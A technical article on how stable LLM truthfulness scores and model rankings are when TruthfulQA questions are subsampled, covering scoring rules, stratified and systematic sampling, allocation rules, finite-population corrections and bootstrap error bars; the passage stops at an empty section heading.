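# How stable LLM truthfulness scores and rankings are when the benchmark questions are resampled

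## Truthfulness benchmarks and what a score on part of one estimates

A truthfulness benchmark is a set of questions used to measure how often a large language model (LLM) states falsehoods. The score is usually the percentage of questions on which the model's answer passes. Researchers use these scores to compare models and to decide whether a change to a model has made it more truthful. Many researchers run only a few hundred of the benchmark's questions, and a different few hundred would have given a somewhat different score. The difference may be too small to matter, or it may be large enough to change which model ranks first.

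### TruthfulQA and its scoring rules

The standard benchmark of this type is *TruthfulQA*. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions, which some people answer falsely because of a misconception or superstition. The questions are meant to elicit imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that a model makes because people often write them. For example, when asked whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that coughing can help. The questions have a median length of nine words and fall into 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracies. The categories vary widely in size. Misconceptions has 100 questions, while some categories in the revised version have only one, according to *DISCO* (2025), a study of ways to steer a model's answers.

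Lin and colleagues wrote the questions in two rounds. In the first, they tried each question on GPT-3 and threw out those it consistently got right, which left 437. In the second, they used what they had learned to write 380 more, without trying them on the model first. Every question has sets of true and false reference answers, and a source for the true ones.

In the main version of the test, the model answers each question in a sentence or so, and a human evaluator marks the answer for truthfulness and informativeness. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model could score 100% on truthfulness by replying "I have no comment" to every question. The informativeness mark is meant to detect this, and many researchers report the share of answers that earn both marks. The best model in 2021 was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%.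 The human participant scored 94% and 87%. Because human marking is slow, Lin and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-3 to do it, and found that it agreed with the human truthfulness marks on 90 to 96% of answers from models it had not trained on. Researchers now mostly use a general-purpose LLM as the judge, the model that marks free-text answers.

There are also multiple-choice versions, which need no judge. *LoFiT* (2024) and *No One Size Fits All* (2026) both describe MC1 questions as having four or five options, exactly one of which is true. The evaluator computes the model's probability for each option as a continuation of the question, and the question scores 1 if the true option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. MC2 allows several true options and gives each question a score from 0 to 1, equal to the fraction of the options' total probability that falls on the true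 ones.

A TruthfulQA score depends heavily on the scoring rule and means little unless the rule is known. *Quantized but Deceptive* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for one model, LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct, under all of these rules. The model got 38.6% on MC1, 58.7% on MC2 and 60.1% for truthful free-text answers. Multiplying the share of truthful free-text answers by the share of informative ones gave only 16.5%.

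The newest version dates from January 2025. Evaluators had been showing the model all the options at once and asking it to pick one. Several false options may paraphrase one another, which makes the odd one out a good guess. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% this way without seeing the question. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, responded with a binary-choice version that pairs one correct answer with one incorrect answer, which they picked by hand to express the misconception. The models they tested ranked in much the same order under both formats, and nearly all scored higher with two options than with about five.

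The change also altered the size of the benchmark. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, count 790 question pairs in 37 categories in the official file, because 27 of the original questions have no suitable incorrect answer on record. (*DISCO* gives 791, though its own training, validation and test portions add up to 790.)

### Other benchmarks, and who still reports TruthfulQA

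HaluEval QA is the other older benchmark that often appears beside TruthfulQA. It pairs an accurate answer to each question with a plausible but made-up one. It is much larger than TruthfulQA. Namjoo and colleagues mention a later benchmark that took 10,000 test examples from HaluEval QA. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes two more recent large benchmarks. AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions in six domains and penalizes wrong answers but not declining to answer. KaBLE has 13,000 questions that test whether a model can tell knowledge from belief.

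Developers of the most capable models seem to have largely stopped reporting TruthfulQA, though the evidence is indirect. Stanford HAI tabulated which of nine responsible-AI benchmarks developers report for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table's factuality benchmark is SimpleQA, and TruthfulQA is not listed. Google DeepMind (2025) reported Gemini 3 Pro's factuality scores on two other tests, FACTS and SimpleQA Verified. In May 2026, the top entry on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard, llm-stats, was Granite 3.3 8B Instruct, a small open model, at 66.9%. It most likely ranked first because the leaderboard lacked the strongest models.

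Researchers who study open models, or methods for making them more truthful, still use TruthfulQA, however, and it is part of the standard open-source testing packages. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026), for example, used all 790 binary questions. In this research literature, scores on a few hundred questions are common, and the differences in dispute are often only two or three percentage points.

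### Items, banks, cells and subsamples

An item is one benchmark question with its reference answers and scoring rule. The scoring rule is part of the item because using MC1 or MC2 on the same question in effect gives two different measurements, as the LLaMA3.1 figures show. The item bank is the full set of items, which has 817 items for the original TruthfulQA and 790 for the binary version.

A cell is one model under one configuration on one benchmark, with its score. The configuration covers whatever the evaluator can vary while keeping the model: the prompt, the language, the decoding method (how the program picks each next word) or the numerical precision of the model's weights. Fu and colleagues varied the last two. They compared models at full 16-bit precision with copies that two compression methods, AWQ and GPTQ, had reduced to 4 bits, and ran each with and without DoLa, a decoding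 method that contrasts the predictions of a model's later and earlier layers. Part of their grid, with MC1 scores in percent, has twelve cells:

| Model and decoding | 16-bit | 4-bit (AWQ) | 4-bit (GPTQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B-Chat | 33.54 | 33.04 | 30.88 |
| LLaMA2-13B-Chat with DoLa | 35.19 | 35.19 | 34.43 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.61 | 36.45 | 36.32 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct with DoLa | 37.08 | 35.56 | 35.57 |

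Fu and colleagues describe TruthfulQA as 817 questions, but the scores in their grid fit a set of 790. A score of 38.61% is 305 correct answers out of 790, and no whole number of correct answers out of 817 gives that figure. They probably scored the revised file. With 790 questions, each one counts for about 0.13 percentage points, so the half-point difference between the first two cells in the top row is four questions.

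A subsample is a set of items that the evaluator draws from the bank without replacement, so no item appears twice. If the evaluator runs 200 of the 817 items, those 200 are the subsample and the other 617 are not run.

### Why evaluators stop at a few hundred items

TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so there is rarely a good reason to leave any out when testing one method on one model. The work grows when a study compares many methods and models. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) covers 15 methods that try to make a model more truthful without retraining it, using five models and three benchmarks. Testing every method on every model would require 61,275 answers on TruthfulQA alone, and a judge would have to mark each one for truthfulness and informativeness. Using 200 questions per combination would reduce that to 15,000 answers.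 Sun did not run the full set of combinations. In the main comparison, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, four methods have results on all 817 questions and the other eleven on 100 to 200. On HaluEval QA, the largest runs used only 500 questions.

Human labour limits the number of questions even further. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) used 100 TruthfulQA questions so that its authors could check every answer by hand. The human baseline in the original TruthfulQA paper used 250 randomly sampled questions, with a suggested time of two minutes each. At that pace, the sample takes more than eight hours, and the full set would take about 27.

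Some papers use subsamples for other reasons. *EdgeJury* (2026) ran all 817 questions to measure accuracy but only 500 to measure response time. *DISCO* has to train on some TruthfulQA questions, which left 243 for its test. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) took 24 questions from each of ten categories, 240 in all, to keep the big categories from dominating. *TriEval* (2026), a testing pipeline for people with little computing power, takes the first 60 questions in the file. Those 60 can represent the other 757 only if the order of the questions is unrelated to their difficulty.

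### Two quantities, two error bars

If a model passes 61% of a random subsample of 200 items, that result estimates, among other things, the model's score on the whole bank. Running the remaining 617 items would give that score with no sampling error.

The 61% also estimates the score the model would get on all the questions of this kind that could have been written. The full bank is only a sample of those questions, so even a complete run leaves some uncertainty about that score, and its error bar has to be wider than the one for the score on the full bank.

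Sun reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 61.1% on all 817 questions with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word. Sun gives a 95% interval of 57.6 to 64.4 (a range from a procedure that should contain the true value about 95 times in 100). Since the run included every question in the bank, the interval only makes sense as an estimate of how the model would score on other questions of the same kind, taking the judge's marks as given.

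The same holds for comparisons between methods. Sun's TRACE-LD, a small trained add-on that adjusts the model's word probabilities, beat greedy decoding on 72 of the 817 questions, lost on 88 and tied on the rest, a net loss of 16 questions, or 2.0 percentage points. TRACE-LD therefore did worse on this bank with this set of marks, and that result needs no error bar. But when Sun reran the same judge on the same answers, the marks changed and TRACE-LD came out 1.0 point ahead. For questions of this kind in general, the interval from the original marks runs from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 1.1, so TRACE-LD could be slightly better or clearly worse.

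The quantity an evaluator needs to estimate depends on the claim. An evaluator who runs 200 items to save money, and would have been content with the full-bank score, only needs to estimate that score. But a claim that a method does or doesn't make models more truthful is about more than 817 particular questions, so a researcher who makes it needs to estimate the score on a wider population of questions, even without mentioning one.

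The second quantity depends on a wider population that is rather vague. Lin and colleagues wrote their questions, partly by trial against one model, rather than drawing them at random from a longer list. They caution that a good score does not imply truthfulness in a specialized domain and that the questions do not come from a deployed system. Their results also show that scores depend heavily on how the questions are written. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-3's average truth score was 0.209 on all the questions but 0.284 on the 380 that they had not first tried on it, which implies roughly 0.14 on the other 437. Some gap was to be expected, since they had kept those 437 because GPT-3 got them wrong, but the score differed by a factor of two even though the same people wrote both sets on the same topics. An error bar for "questions of this kind" assumes that any further questions would come from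 the same people working in the same way, and most readers of a benchmark score probably have something broader in mind.

### What repeated subsampling asks

If model A beats model B on 200 benchmark items, repeated subsampling can show how often a different 200 would have put B ahead. The evaluator draws a subsample, calculates the scores and records the conclusion, then puts the items back and draws again, perhaps a thousand times. This requires results for every item in the bank but no new answers from the models, so people mostly use it on stored data to check how far a smaller run could have been trusted. Stanford AIMS Lab's *TruthfulQA-MC*, for example, has item-by-item MC1 results for 150 models on the 817 questions.

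In Sun's stored answers, TRACE-LD trails greedy decoding by 4.0 points on the first 100 questions and by 2.0 points on all 817. The gap differs only because of which questions are included, since the answers and their marks are the same in both cases. A single subset cannot show how often the order of the two methods would have changed, which is the reason for drawing many.

All of these draws come from one bank, though, and they overlap. Two random draws of 400 from the 817 items share about 196 on average, and two draws of all 817 are identical. As the subsamples grow, their scores therefore vary less and approach the full bank's score, even if the bank poorly represents the other questions that could have been written.

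## Drawing a stratified subsample

A simple random draw of 200 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions includes about 16 law questions on average, but the number ranges from about 9 to 22 in 95% of draws. A model that does badly on law will score lower on a draw with 22 law questions than on one with 9. An evaluator can remove this variation by dividing the questions into strata (groups such as topic categories), fixing in advance how many to take from each, and drawing that number at random within each stratum.

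### The procedure

1. Choose the strata before looking at any scores, and put every item in exactly one of them. On TruthfulQA the 38 categories are the obvious choice, since Lin and colleagues chose the labels in advance and did not show them to the models.
2. Choose the total number of items, n, and split it among the strata.
3. Within each stratum, draw the required number of items at random without replacement.
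4. Use the same items for every cell. Otherwise part of the gap between two models may come from one of them having had easier questions.
5. Record the random seed, the strata and the identifiers of the items. A seed is not enough, because the same seed can produce a different draw after a software update or a change in the order of the file. The copy of the benchmark on a popular data-sharing platform, Hugging Face's *truthful qa*, has no identifier column, so the evaluator has to save the question texts, or the row numbers along with the version of the file.
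6. Put all the items back and repeat with a new seed until there are K subsamples. The number of items per stratum normally stays the same each time.

### Three ways to split the sample

Suppose stratum h has N_h of the bank's N items, so that its share is W_h = N_h / N, and the evaluator draws n_h items from it. Let S_h be the standard deviation of the item scores within the stratum. For items that score 0 or 1, S_h is close to √(p_h(1 − p_h)), where p_h is the stratum's pass rate. Whatever the split, the estimate of the full-bank score is the sum over strata of W_h times the pass rate in the sample from stratum h. The three standard rules differ in how they set n_h, and so in how much each item has to count. With H strata, they are:

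| Allocation | Items from stratum h | Weight of each item | What the evaluator must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | n × N_h / N | 1 / n | Stratum sizes |
| Equal | n / H | H × N_h / (N × n) | Stratum sizes |
| Neyman | n × N_h S_h / Σ N_g S_g | N_h / (N × n_h) | Stratum sizes and every S_h |

The plain percentage correct estimates the full-bank score under proportional allocation, because all the weights are the same, but not under the other two allocations.

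Neyman allocation (Neyman, 1934) gives the smallest variance for a given n by taking more items from strata where results vary more. This usually changes little on right-or-wrong items, because the standard deviation within a stratum, S_h, is 0.50 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.46 at 30% or 70%. It falls to 0.30 at 10% or 90%, so the rule matters mainly when a model passes nearly all or nearly none of the items in some strata. S_h also differs between models, so when all the models have to share the same items, no single Neyman allocation is best for all of them.

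### How much variance stratifying removes

Over repeated draws, the variance of the stratified estimate is

Σ W_h² (1 − f_h) S_h² / n_h

where f_h = n_h / N_h is the share of the stratum that the evaluator draws, and 1 − f_h is the finite-population correction. Under proportional allocation f_h is the same everywhere, and the formula becomes (1 − f) / n times Σ W_h S_h², the average variance within strata. For a simple random draw, the same factor multiplies the variance of the whole bank, S². When the strata are large,

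S² ≈ Σ W_h S_h² + Σ W_h (p_h − p)²

where p is the full-bank pass rate. The second sum is the variance between strata, and it is the only part that proportional allocation removes. Items of unequal difficulty within a category cause as much movement as before.

If a question bank has two strata of equal size and a model passes 80% of one and 40% of the other, its overall score is 60% and the variance of a single item is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The variances within the strata are 0.16 and 0.24, which average 0.20. Stratifying therefore reduces the variance of the estimate by 17%, but its standard error by only 9%, since √(0.20 / 0.24) = 0.913. With 200 items and no finite-population correction, the standard error falls from 3.5 percentage points to 3.2. A simple random draw would need 240 items to match that. Neyman allocation would take 90 items from the easy stratum and 110 from the hard one,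 and would reduce the variance by only another 1%.

A 40-point gap between two halves of a question bank is already large. TruthfulQA also divides into 437 questions that Lin and colleagues screened with GPT-3 and 380 that they did not. GPT-3 scored about twice as high on the unscreened questions, yet stratifying on this division would remove only about 3% of the variance.

Categories look more promising, because their scores are often far apart. In *A Debate-Driven Experiment on LLM Hallucinations and Accuracy* (2024), one configuration scored 92.5% on Misconceptions, 65.4% on Fiction and 28.6% on Weather. Some of this spread is noise, though. The History score was 100% for the baseline and 0% for all three debate configurations, which suggests that it was based on very few questions. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) compared two rules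 for choosing an answer, MaxRatio and MaxPost. With LLaMA-2 7B, MaxRatio did better in 28 categories and worse in 7, and its advantage reached 70 points in some categories. These per-category results are less conclusive, according to the paper, because the categories are small.

Chance differences between categories make stratifying look more useful than it is. If someone assigned the 38 labels to the 817 questions at random, the categories would still account for about 4.5% of the variance (37/816) on average, with no gain in precision. If the real categories account for 10%, an evaluator should expect stratifying to reduce the variance of the estimate by about 6% and its standard deviation by about 3%. An evaluator can calculate the actual share from Stanford AIMS Lab's item-by-item results. Stratifying makes a comparison between two models more precise only if the gap between their scores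 differs from category to category.

### Strata that predict the answer

Much larger gains are possible when the strata predict which items a model will get right. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, tested this in computer vision, where the main cost is paying people to label images. Their procedure is to predict the chance that the model is right on each image, group the images by that prediction, sample from each group, label the sampled images and compute the estimate. They used ten groups and based the predictions on the confidence of either the model under test or a stronger one.

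The benefit of stratifying varied widely between datasets. With stratification, the evaluator needed about a tenth as many labels for the same precision on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and about a fifth as many on Stanford Cars. Stratifying didn't help on Dmlab Frames, where the predictions for images the model got right mostly overlapped with those for images it got wrong.

To get a tenfold gain from two equal strata, a model would have to pass about 97.5% of the questions in one and 2.5% in the other. Topic categories don't come close. Results from other models might do better, since they show which questions are hard, but in 2021 they would not have helped much. Lin and colleagues took the largest model from each of four families and counted how many answered each question truthfully. All four were truthful on 4.2% of the questions, and none were on 26.2%. If the models'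 results had been independent, the figures would have been about 0.9% and 19%. The full counts imply an average correlation of about 0.17 between two models' results. If a shared difficulty explains that correlation, strata that captured it perfectly would have removed something like 17% of the variance for a typical model, about as much as in the example with two strata. Current models may well agree more than those four did.

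Neyman allocation was less reliable in these experiments. In theory, it is better than proportional allocation, which is better than a simple random draw, but only if the evaluator knows each S_h. Fogliato and colleagues had to estimate S_h from the model's confidence, and Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than both alternatives. On another image dataset, Pascal VOC 2007, it took too few images from the group with predicted accuracy close to 1, although results in that group varied considerably. It always did at least as well as a simple random draw when the predictions came from the stronger model and the researchers had calibrated them to match observed accuracy. They generally recommend stratifying with proportional allocation.

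### Learning the allocation during the run

An evaluator who does not know S_h could also estimate it while sampling. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) chooses the items one at a time. After n_h items have been drawn from stratum h, drawing one more reduces the variance by an amount proportional to N_h² S_h² / (n_h(n_h + 1)). If the values of S_h are known, always choosing the stratum with the largest reduction gives the best possible allocation.

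Simply putting the standard deviations observed so far into this formula can fail badly. If the evaluator begins with two items per stratum, the two results from a stratum with an 80% pass rate will be the same 68% of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the stratum may never get another item. TS-Neyman instead draws a plausible variance for each stratum at random, from a distribution that is wide when there are few results, and uses that draw in the formula. A stratum with few results therefore still gets chosen sometimes.

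In simulations with five strata, its efficiency was within 5% of the best possible allocation for one type of score and within about 15% for right-or-wrong results. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, its efficiency was within about 8% of the best possible, and its mean squared error was roughly 7 to 14% lower than with equal allocation. Rules that relied on the observed standard deviations were sometimes more than ten times worse when they started from very few results.

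This method suits an evaluator who wants one model's score and for whom each label is expensive. It is much less useful for comparing models on TruthfulQA. Two starting items from each of the 38 categories would take up 76 of a sample of 200. The choice of later items also depends on the model's own results, so two models would get different questions. Proportional allocation avoids both problems and is the better default, since Neyman allocation usually gains little on right-or-wrong items.

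### Rounding in small categories

Proportional allocation rarely gives whole numbers, and TruthfulQA has many small categories. The 817 questions divide as follows:

| Category size | Categories, with number of questions | Total | Expected in a draw of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Misconceptions 100 | 100 | 24.5 |
| 55–64 | Law 64, Health 55, Sociology 55 | 174 | 42.6 |
| 24–31 | Economics 31, Fiction 30, Paranormal 26, Conspiracies 25, History 24, Stereotypes 24 | 160 | 39.2 |
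| 15–23 | Confusion: People 23, Superstitions 22, Indexical Error: Other 21, Language 21, Myths and Fairytales 21, Psychology 19, Proverbs 18, Weather 17, Indexical Error: Time 16, Misquotations 16, Nutrition 16, Confusion: Places 15, Religion 15 | 240 | 58.8 |
| 8–14 | Distraction 14, Logical Falsehood 14, Advertising 13, Misinformation 12, Indexical Error: Location 11, Education 10, Politics 10, Finance 9, Indexical Error: Identity 9, Science 9, Subjective 9, Confusion: Other 8 | 128 | 31.3 |
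| 4–6 | Mandela Effect 6, Statistics 5, Misconceptions: Topical 4 | 15 | 3.7 |

A draw of 200 takes 24.5% of the bank. At that rate, the smallest category here, with four questions, would contribute 0.98 items on average, a category of three would contribute 0.7, and each single-question category in the revised file would contribute about a quarter of an item. Rounding each category's share to the nearest whole number gives a total of 196 items, four short of the target.

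One solution is to merge small categories. Misconceptions: Topical can join Misconceptions, the four Indexical Error categories can form one stratum of 57 questions, and the three Confusion categories another of 46. That leaves 32 strata, of which only Statistics and Mandela Effect have fewer than nine questions. *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing the safety of LLMs, describes TruthfulQA with a shorter list of topics and an "Other" group for the rest. Merging keeps the estimate unbiased, but it increases the variance within strata if the merged categories differ in difficulty.

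Another option is to take at least one item from every category and use weights to correct for oversampling the small ones. The single item from a three-question category then gets a weight of three, while a typical item gets a weight of about four. One item is enough to estimate a category's score, but estimating its S_h takes at least two.

The method of largest remainders makes the sample exactly 200 items. The evaluator rounds every expected number down, which gives 181 items on TruthfulQA, and then adds one item to each of the 19 categories that lost the largest fractions. Misconceptions gets 25 items, Health 14, Mandela Effect 2 and Misconceptions: Topical 1. The sampling rates then range from 20% to 33%, so strictly the evaluator should still use the weights W_h, but leaving them out changes the score little at this sample size. If the categories rounded up scored 10 points higher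 than those rounded down, the unweighted percentage would be too high by about a quarter of a point.

Morikawa and colleagues point out that their item-by-item rule with known standard deviations is the same as Huntington–Hill apportionment, the method used to divide US House seats among the states. If S_h is equal in all categories, the rule becomes a form of proportional allocation that gives every category at least one item. On TruthfulQA at n = 200, the result differs from the largest-remainders allocation by two items, which move from Health and Sociology to Education and Politics.

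Allocation is harder with smaller samples. At n = 100, the largest remainders method allocates no items to Misconceptions: Topical. The allocation is the same in every draw, so that category's four questions never appear in any of the K subsamples, and weighting cannot make up for their absence. Three categories with 21 questions each also tie for the last item.

Systematic sampling avoids this. The evaluator sorts the items by category, picks a random starting point among the first few and then takes every 4.085th item (817 / 200), rounding to a whole position each time. Every item has the same 24.5% chance of selection, so the unweighted percentage is correct on average. A category of three questions, for example, contributes one item in 73% of draws and none in the rest. But if the list stays in a fixed order, there are only 817 possible samples, and items a few places apart never appear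 together. Shuffling the items within each category before every draw solves this. One systematic sample does not give an unbiased estimate of its own variance, but an evaluator with stored results can repeat the draw and measure the variance directly.

For samples of 200 or more questions, the choice between these methods hardly affects the score. For 100 or fewer, systematic sampling with a fresh shuffle or merged categories is safer.

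### What equal allocation estimates

Some researchers want every topic to count equally. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*, for example, samples 24 questions from each of ten major categories, using the size of the smallest as the limit for all. This matches the category counts, since the ten largest categories range from Misconceptions, with 100 questions, to History and Stereotypes, with 24 each.

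If those are the ten, the sample excludes the other 28 categories, which contain 383 of the 817 questions. Misconceptions makes up 23% of the questions in the ten categories but only 10% of the sample. History and Stereotypes have only 24 questions each, so every draw includes all of them, and these two categories add nothing to the variation between draws. The plain average over the 240 questions estimates the mean of the ten category scores, which can be far from the full-bank score. For example, a model that passed 80% of a 100-question category and 40% of a 24-question category would score 72% on all 124 questions but 60% under equal allocation.

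The ten-category design was reasonable for the paper's purpose, which was to measure how many categories a model handles well. An evaluator could use weights to estimate the score on the 434 questions in those ten categories, but not the score on all 817 questions in the bank.

Equal allocation would cover all 38 categories but make the full-bank estimate less precise. Taking five items from each category would give 189 questions, because Misconceptions: Topical has only four. If S_h were the same in every category, the weighted full-bank estimate would have about twice the variance of one from a proportional sample of the same size. A proportional sample of about 110 questions would be as precise.

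### Taking the first questions in the file

*TriEval* used the first 60 questions. In Hugging Face's copy of the file, 20 of these are from Misconceptions, 10 from Misquotations, 10 from Conspiracies, 9 from Superstitions, 9 from Paranormal and 2 from Proverbs. Those six categories contain a quarter of the benchmark's questions. A proportional sample of 60 would have about 7 questions from Misconceptions, 5 from Law and 4 each from Health and Sociology, but the first 60 include none from those last three categories. All 60 are also among the 437 questions labelled "Adversarial", which Lin and colleagues screened with GPT-3.

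The sample may have been even smaller, because *TriEval* reports using 60 questions but its results table counts correct answers out of 30. The first 30 rows come from three categories: 20 from Misconceptions, 9 from Misquotations and 1 from Proverbs.

*TriEval* scored Llama 3 8B 17.0 points below its published MC1 score, Mistral 7B 3.3 points above and Gemma 2 9B 12.3 points above. The paper attributes the Llama gap mainly to sampling variance. For a random sample of 30 questions and a true score of 57%, the standard error would be about 9 points, so a 17-point gap would be unusual but not extraordinary. But that calculation does not apply here, because *TriEval* used the first 30 questions in the file, not a random sample. *TriEval* also asked the models to choose a lettered option, which MC1 does not do, so its results cannot separate the effect of the format from the effect of the questions.

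Repeating such a run does not help, because it uses the same 60 questions every time. Two runs can produce identical scores that are still far from the full-bank score. An evaluator who can run only 60 questions could shuffle the file with a recorded seed and take the first 60, which keeps the run the same size and gives all 817 questions the same chance of selection.

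## How far one configuration's score moves between subsamples

Llama-3-8B-Instruct with greedy decoding passed 499 of TruthfulQA's 817 items in Sun's comparison, or 61.1%. A random draw of 200 items will include about 122 of those 499 on average, but one draw may include 115 and another 130, which gives scores of 57.5% and 65%. How much the score typically moves depends only on the full-bank score, the number of items drawn and the size of the bank, so an evaluator can calculate it without drawing any subsamples.

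### The standard deviation of a score

An item counts as 1 if the model passes it and 0 if not, and p is the share of the bank's N items that the model passes. The result on one randomly chosen item has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.238 when p is 61.1%. If the evaluator put each item back before drawing the next, the results would be independent, and the average of n results would have a variance of p(1 − p)/n.

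Without replacement, the results depend slightly on each other. Once a passed item has left the bank, the next item is a little less likely to be a pass, so every pair of results has the same small negative covariance, c. A draw of all N items shows how large c is. The number of passes in such a draw never changes, so its variance must be zero, and that variance is also the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances:

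N p(1 − p) + N(N − 1) c = 0, so c = −p(1 − p) / (N − 1)

For a draw of n items, the number of passes has a variance of n p(1 − p) + n(n − 1) c. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the score:

p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1)

The second factor is the finite-population correction, which is close to 1 when the subsample is a small part of the bank and 0 when it includes every item. For 200 of 817 items, the correction is 617/816, or 0.756, and the standard deviation of the score is √(0.238/200 × 0.756), or 3.0 percentage points.

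| Items drawn | Standard deviation around the full-bank score (points) | Where 95% of draws score | Standard error for the wider population of questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 52–70% | 4.9 |
| 200 | 3.0 | 55–67% | 3.4 |
| 300 | 2.2 | 57–65% | 2.8 |
| 500 | 1.4 | 58–64% | 2.2 |
| 817 | 0 | 61.1% | 1.7 |

These figures hold for most mid-range scores, because p(1 − p) changes slowly near p = 0.5. A score of 38.6% also has a standard deviation of 3.0 points at n = 200, while a score of 90% has a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

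An evaluator who has run only one subsample doesn't know p, but the subsample's score is a good enough substitute. The unlucky draw at 57.5% gives an estimated error bar of 3.0 points and the lucky one at 65% gives 2.9, so one run of 200 items is enough to put an error bar on a score.

When items receive fractional scores, as in MC2, the evaluator should use the observed variance of the item scores instead of p(1 − p). The observed variance is smaller unless every item scores 0 or 1. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that the developers of Llama 3 used the p(1 − p) formula even for fractional scores, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

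### The error for questions nobody has written

Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an infinite population of questions, so the standard error needs no finite-population correction. It is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 3.4 points at n = 200.

The two standard errors in the table are consistent with each other. A subsample's score differs from the full-bank score by about 3.0 points, and the full-bank score differs from the wider population's by about 1.7. The squares of these errors add, so the combined error is √(3.0² + 1.7²), or about 3.4 points. Running more of the bank reduces only the first error. The second is the standard error of a complete run, and it gives a 95% interval of 1.96 × 1.7 = 3.3 points on either side of the score, close to Sun's.

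The distinction matters for TruthfulQA because its question bank is small. If 200 items were drawn from AA-Omniscience's 6,000, a model with the same score would have a standard error of 3.4 points for either quantity.

### Why the range grows with the number of draws

A researcher who repeats the draw K times may report the range, the highest score minus the lowest. A further draw can widen the range but never narrow it, so the range depends on K as well as on how much the score varies. For scores with a roughly normal distribution, the average range is a known multiple of the standard deviation. For the 61.1% cell, in percentage points:

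| Draws (K) | Average range in standard deviations | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.69 | 7.7 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 10.6 | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 14.1 | 9.2 | 4.2 |
| 30 | 4.09 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 5.6 |

Five draws of 200 items should therefore spread over about 7 points, and thirty draws over about 12, although the score is equally stable in both cases. Ranges from studies with different K can be compared by dividing each range by the multiple for its K, which gives an estimate of the standard deviation. This estimate is rough when K is small. With five draws, it is typically off by more than a third, and calculating the standard deviation directly from the five scores is hardly better.

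A single range is also unreliable. With five draws of 200, nine in ten ranges fall between about 3 and 12 points, so a cell with a range of 4 isn't necessarily more stable than a cell with a range of 10. In a large grid, some cells will have extreme ranges by chance. Sun's 15 methods on five models would make 75 cells. If they all had a standard deviation of 3.0 points and independent ranges, the largest range would be about 14 points and the smallest about 2. In practice the cells would share the same five draws, which makes their ranges more alike, but the largest would still be well above the average of 7. Readers can easily mistake a headline such as "scores moved by up to 14 points" for a description of a typical cell, when it describes the cell with the largest range.

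The range is also not a confidence interval, because its confidence level changes with K. Five draws all land on the same side of the full-bank score about one time in 16, so their range contains that score about 94% of the time, compared with 75% for three draws and 99.8% for ten. The range also widens as the evaluator collects more data, whereas a confidence interval should narrow. Five draws of 200 cover about 616 different items, and the combined score on those items has a standard deviation of only 1.0 point. A 95% interval for the full-bank score would therefore be about 4 points wide, compared with an average range of 7.

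### Overlapping draws, disjoint splits and the bootstrap

Subsamples drawn from the same question bank overlap, so their scores differ less than those of separate samples from the wider population would. Two random draws of 200 from 817 questions share about 49 on average (200 × 200 / 817). The variance between draws of n questions from a bank of N therefore understates the sampling variance for the wider population by a fraction n/N, which is 24% for draws of 200 and 61% for draws of 500. Dividing the standard deviation between draws by √(1 − n/N) corrects for this, raising it from 3.0 to 3.4 at n = 200 and from 1.4 to 2.2 at n = 500.

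Averaging many draws can be more misleading. The average of 30 draws of 200 questions estimates the full-bank score with a standard error of 3.0/√30, or about 0.5 points. As an estimate for the wider population of questions, its standard error is still about 1.8 points, slightly larger than that of a single complete run.

An evaluator can avoid the overlap by shuffling the 817 items and dividing them into four disjoint sets of about 204. Scores on these sets differ as much as scores on separate samples from the wider population would, so their standard deviation, which averages 3.4 points, needs no correction. But with only four sets, an estimate from one split is typically off by about 40%. The method doesn't work for sets of 500, because 817 items are only enough for one. The evaluator can reshuffle and average the variance over many splits, but this only brings the result closer to what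 the formula already gives.

The bootstrap imitates a fresh sample of questions by drawing n items with replacement from the n items that the evaluator ran. Some items appear twice or more in a resample and about 37% don't appear at all. The standard deviation over many resamples approximates √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error for the wider population. Unlike repeated subsampling, the bootstrap doesn't require results on the whole bank, so it works for someone who has run only 200 items. For the 61.1% cell, the methods compare as follows:

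| Procedure | Standard deviation (points) | Error that it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated draws of 200 from 817, without replacement | 3.0 | A 200-item score against the full-bank score |
| Four disjoint sets of about 204 | 3.4 | A 200-item score against the wider population |
| Bootstrap of one run of 200 | 3.4 | A 200-item score against the wider population |
| Bootstrap of all 817 | 1.7 | The full-bank score against the wider population |

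Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated, because the formula gives the same answer. Repeated subsampling is unnecessary for one cell's percentage score for the same reason, but it is useful for results with no simple formula, such as how often a ranking changes.

### Spreads that researchers have measured

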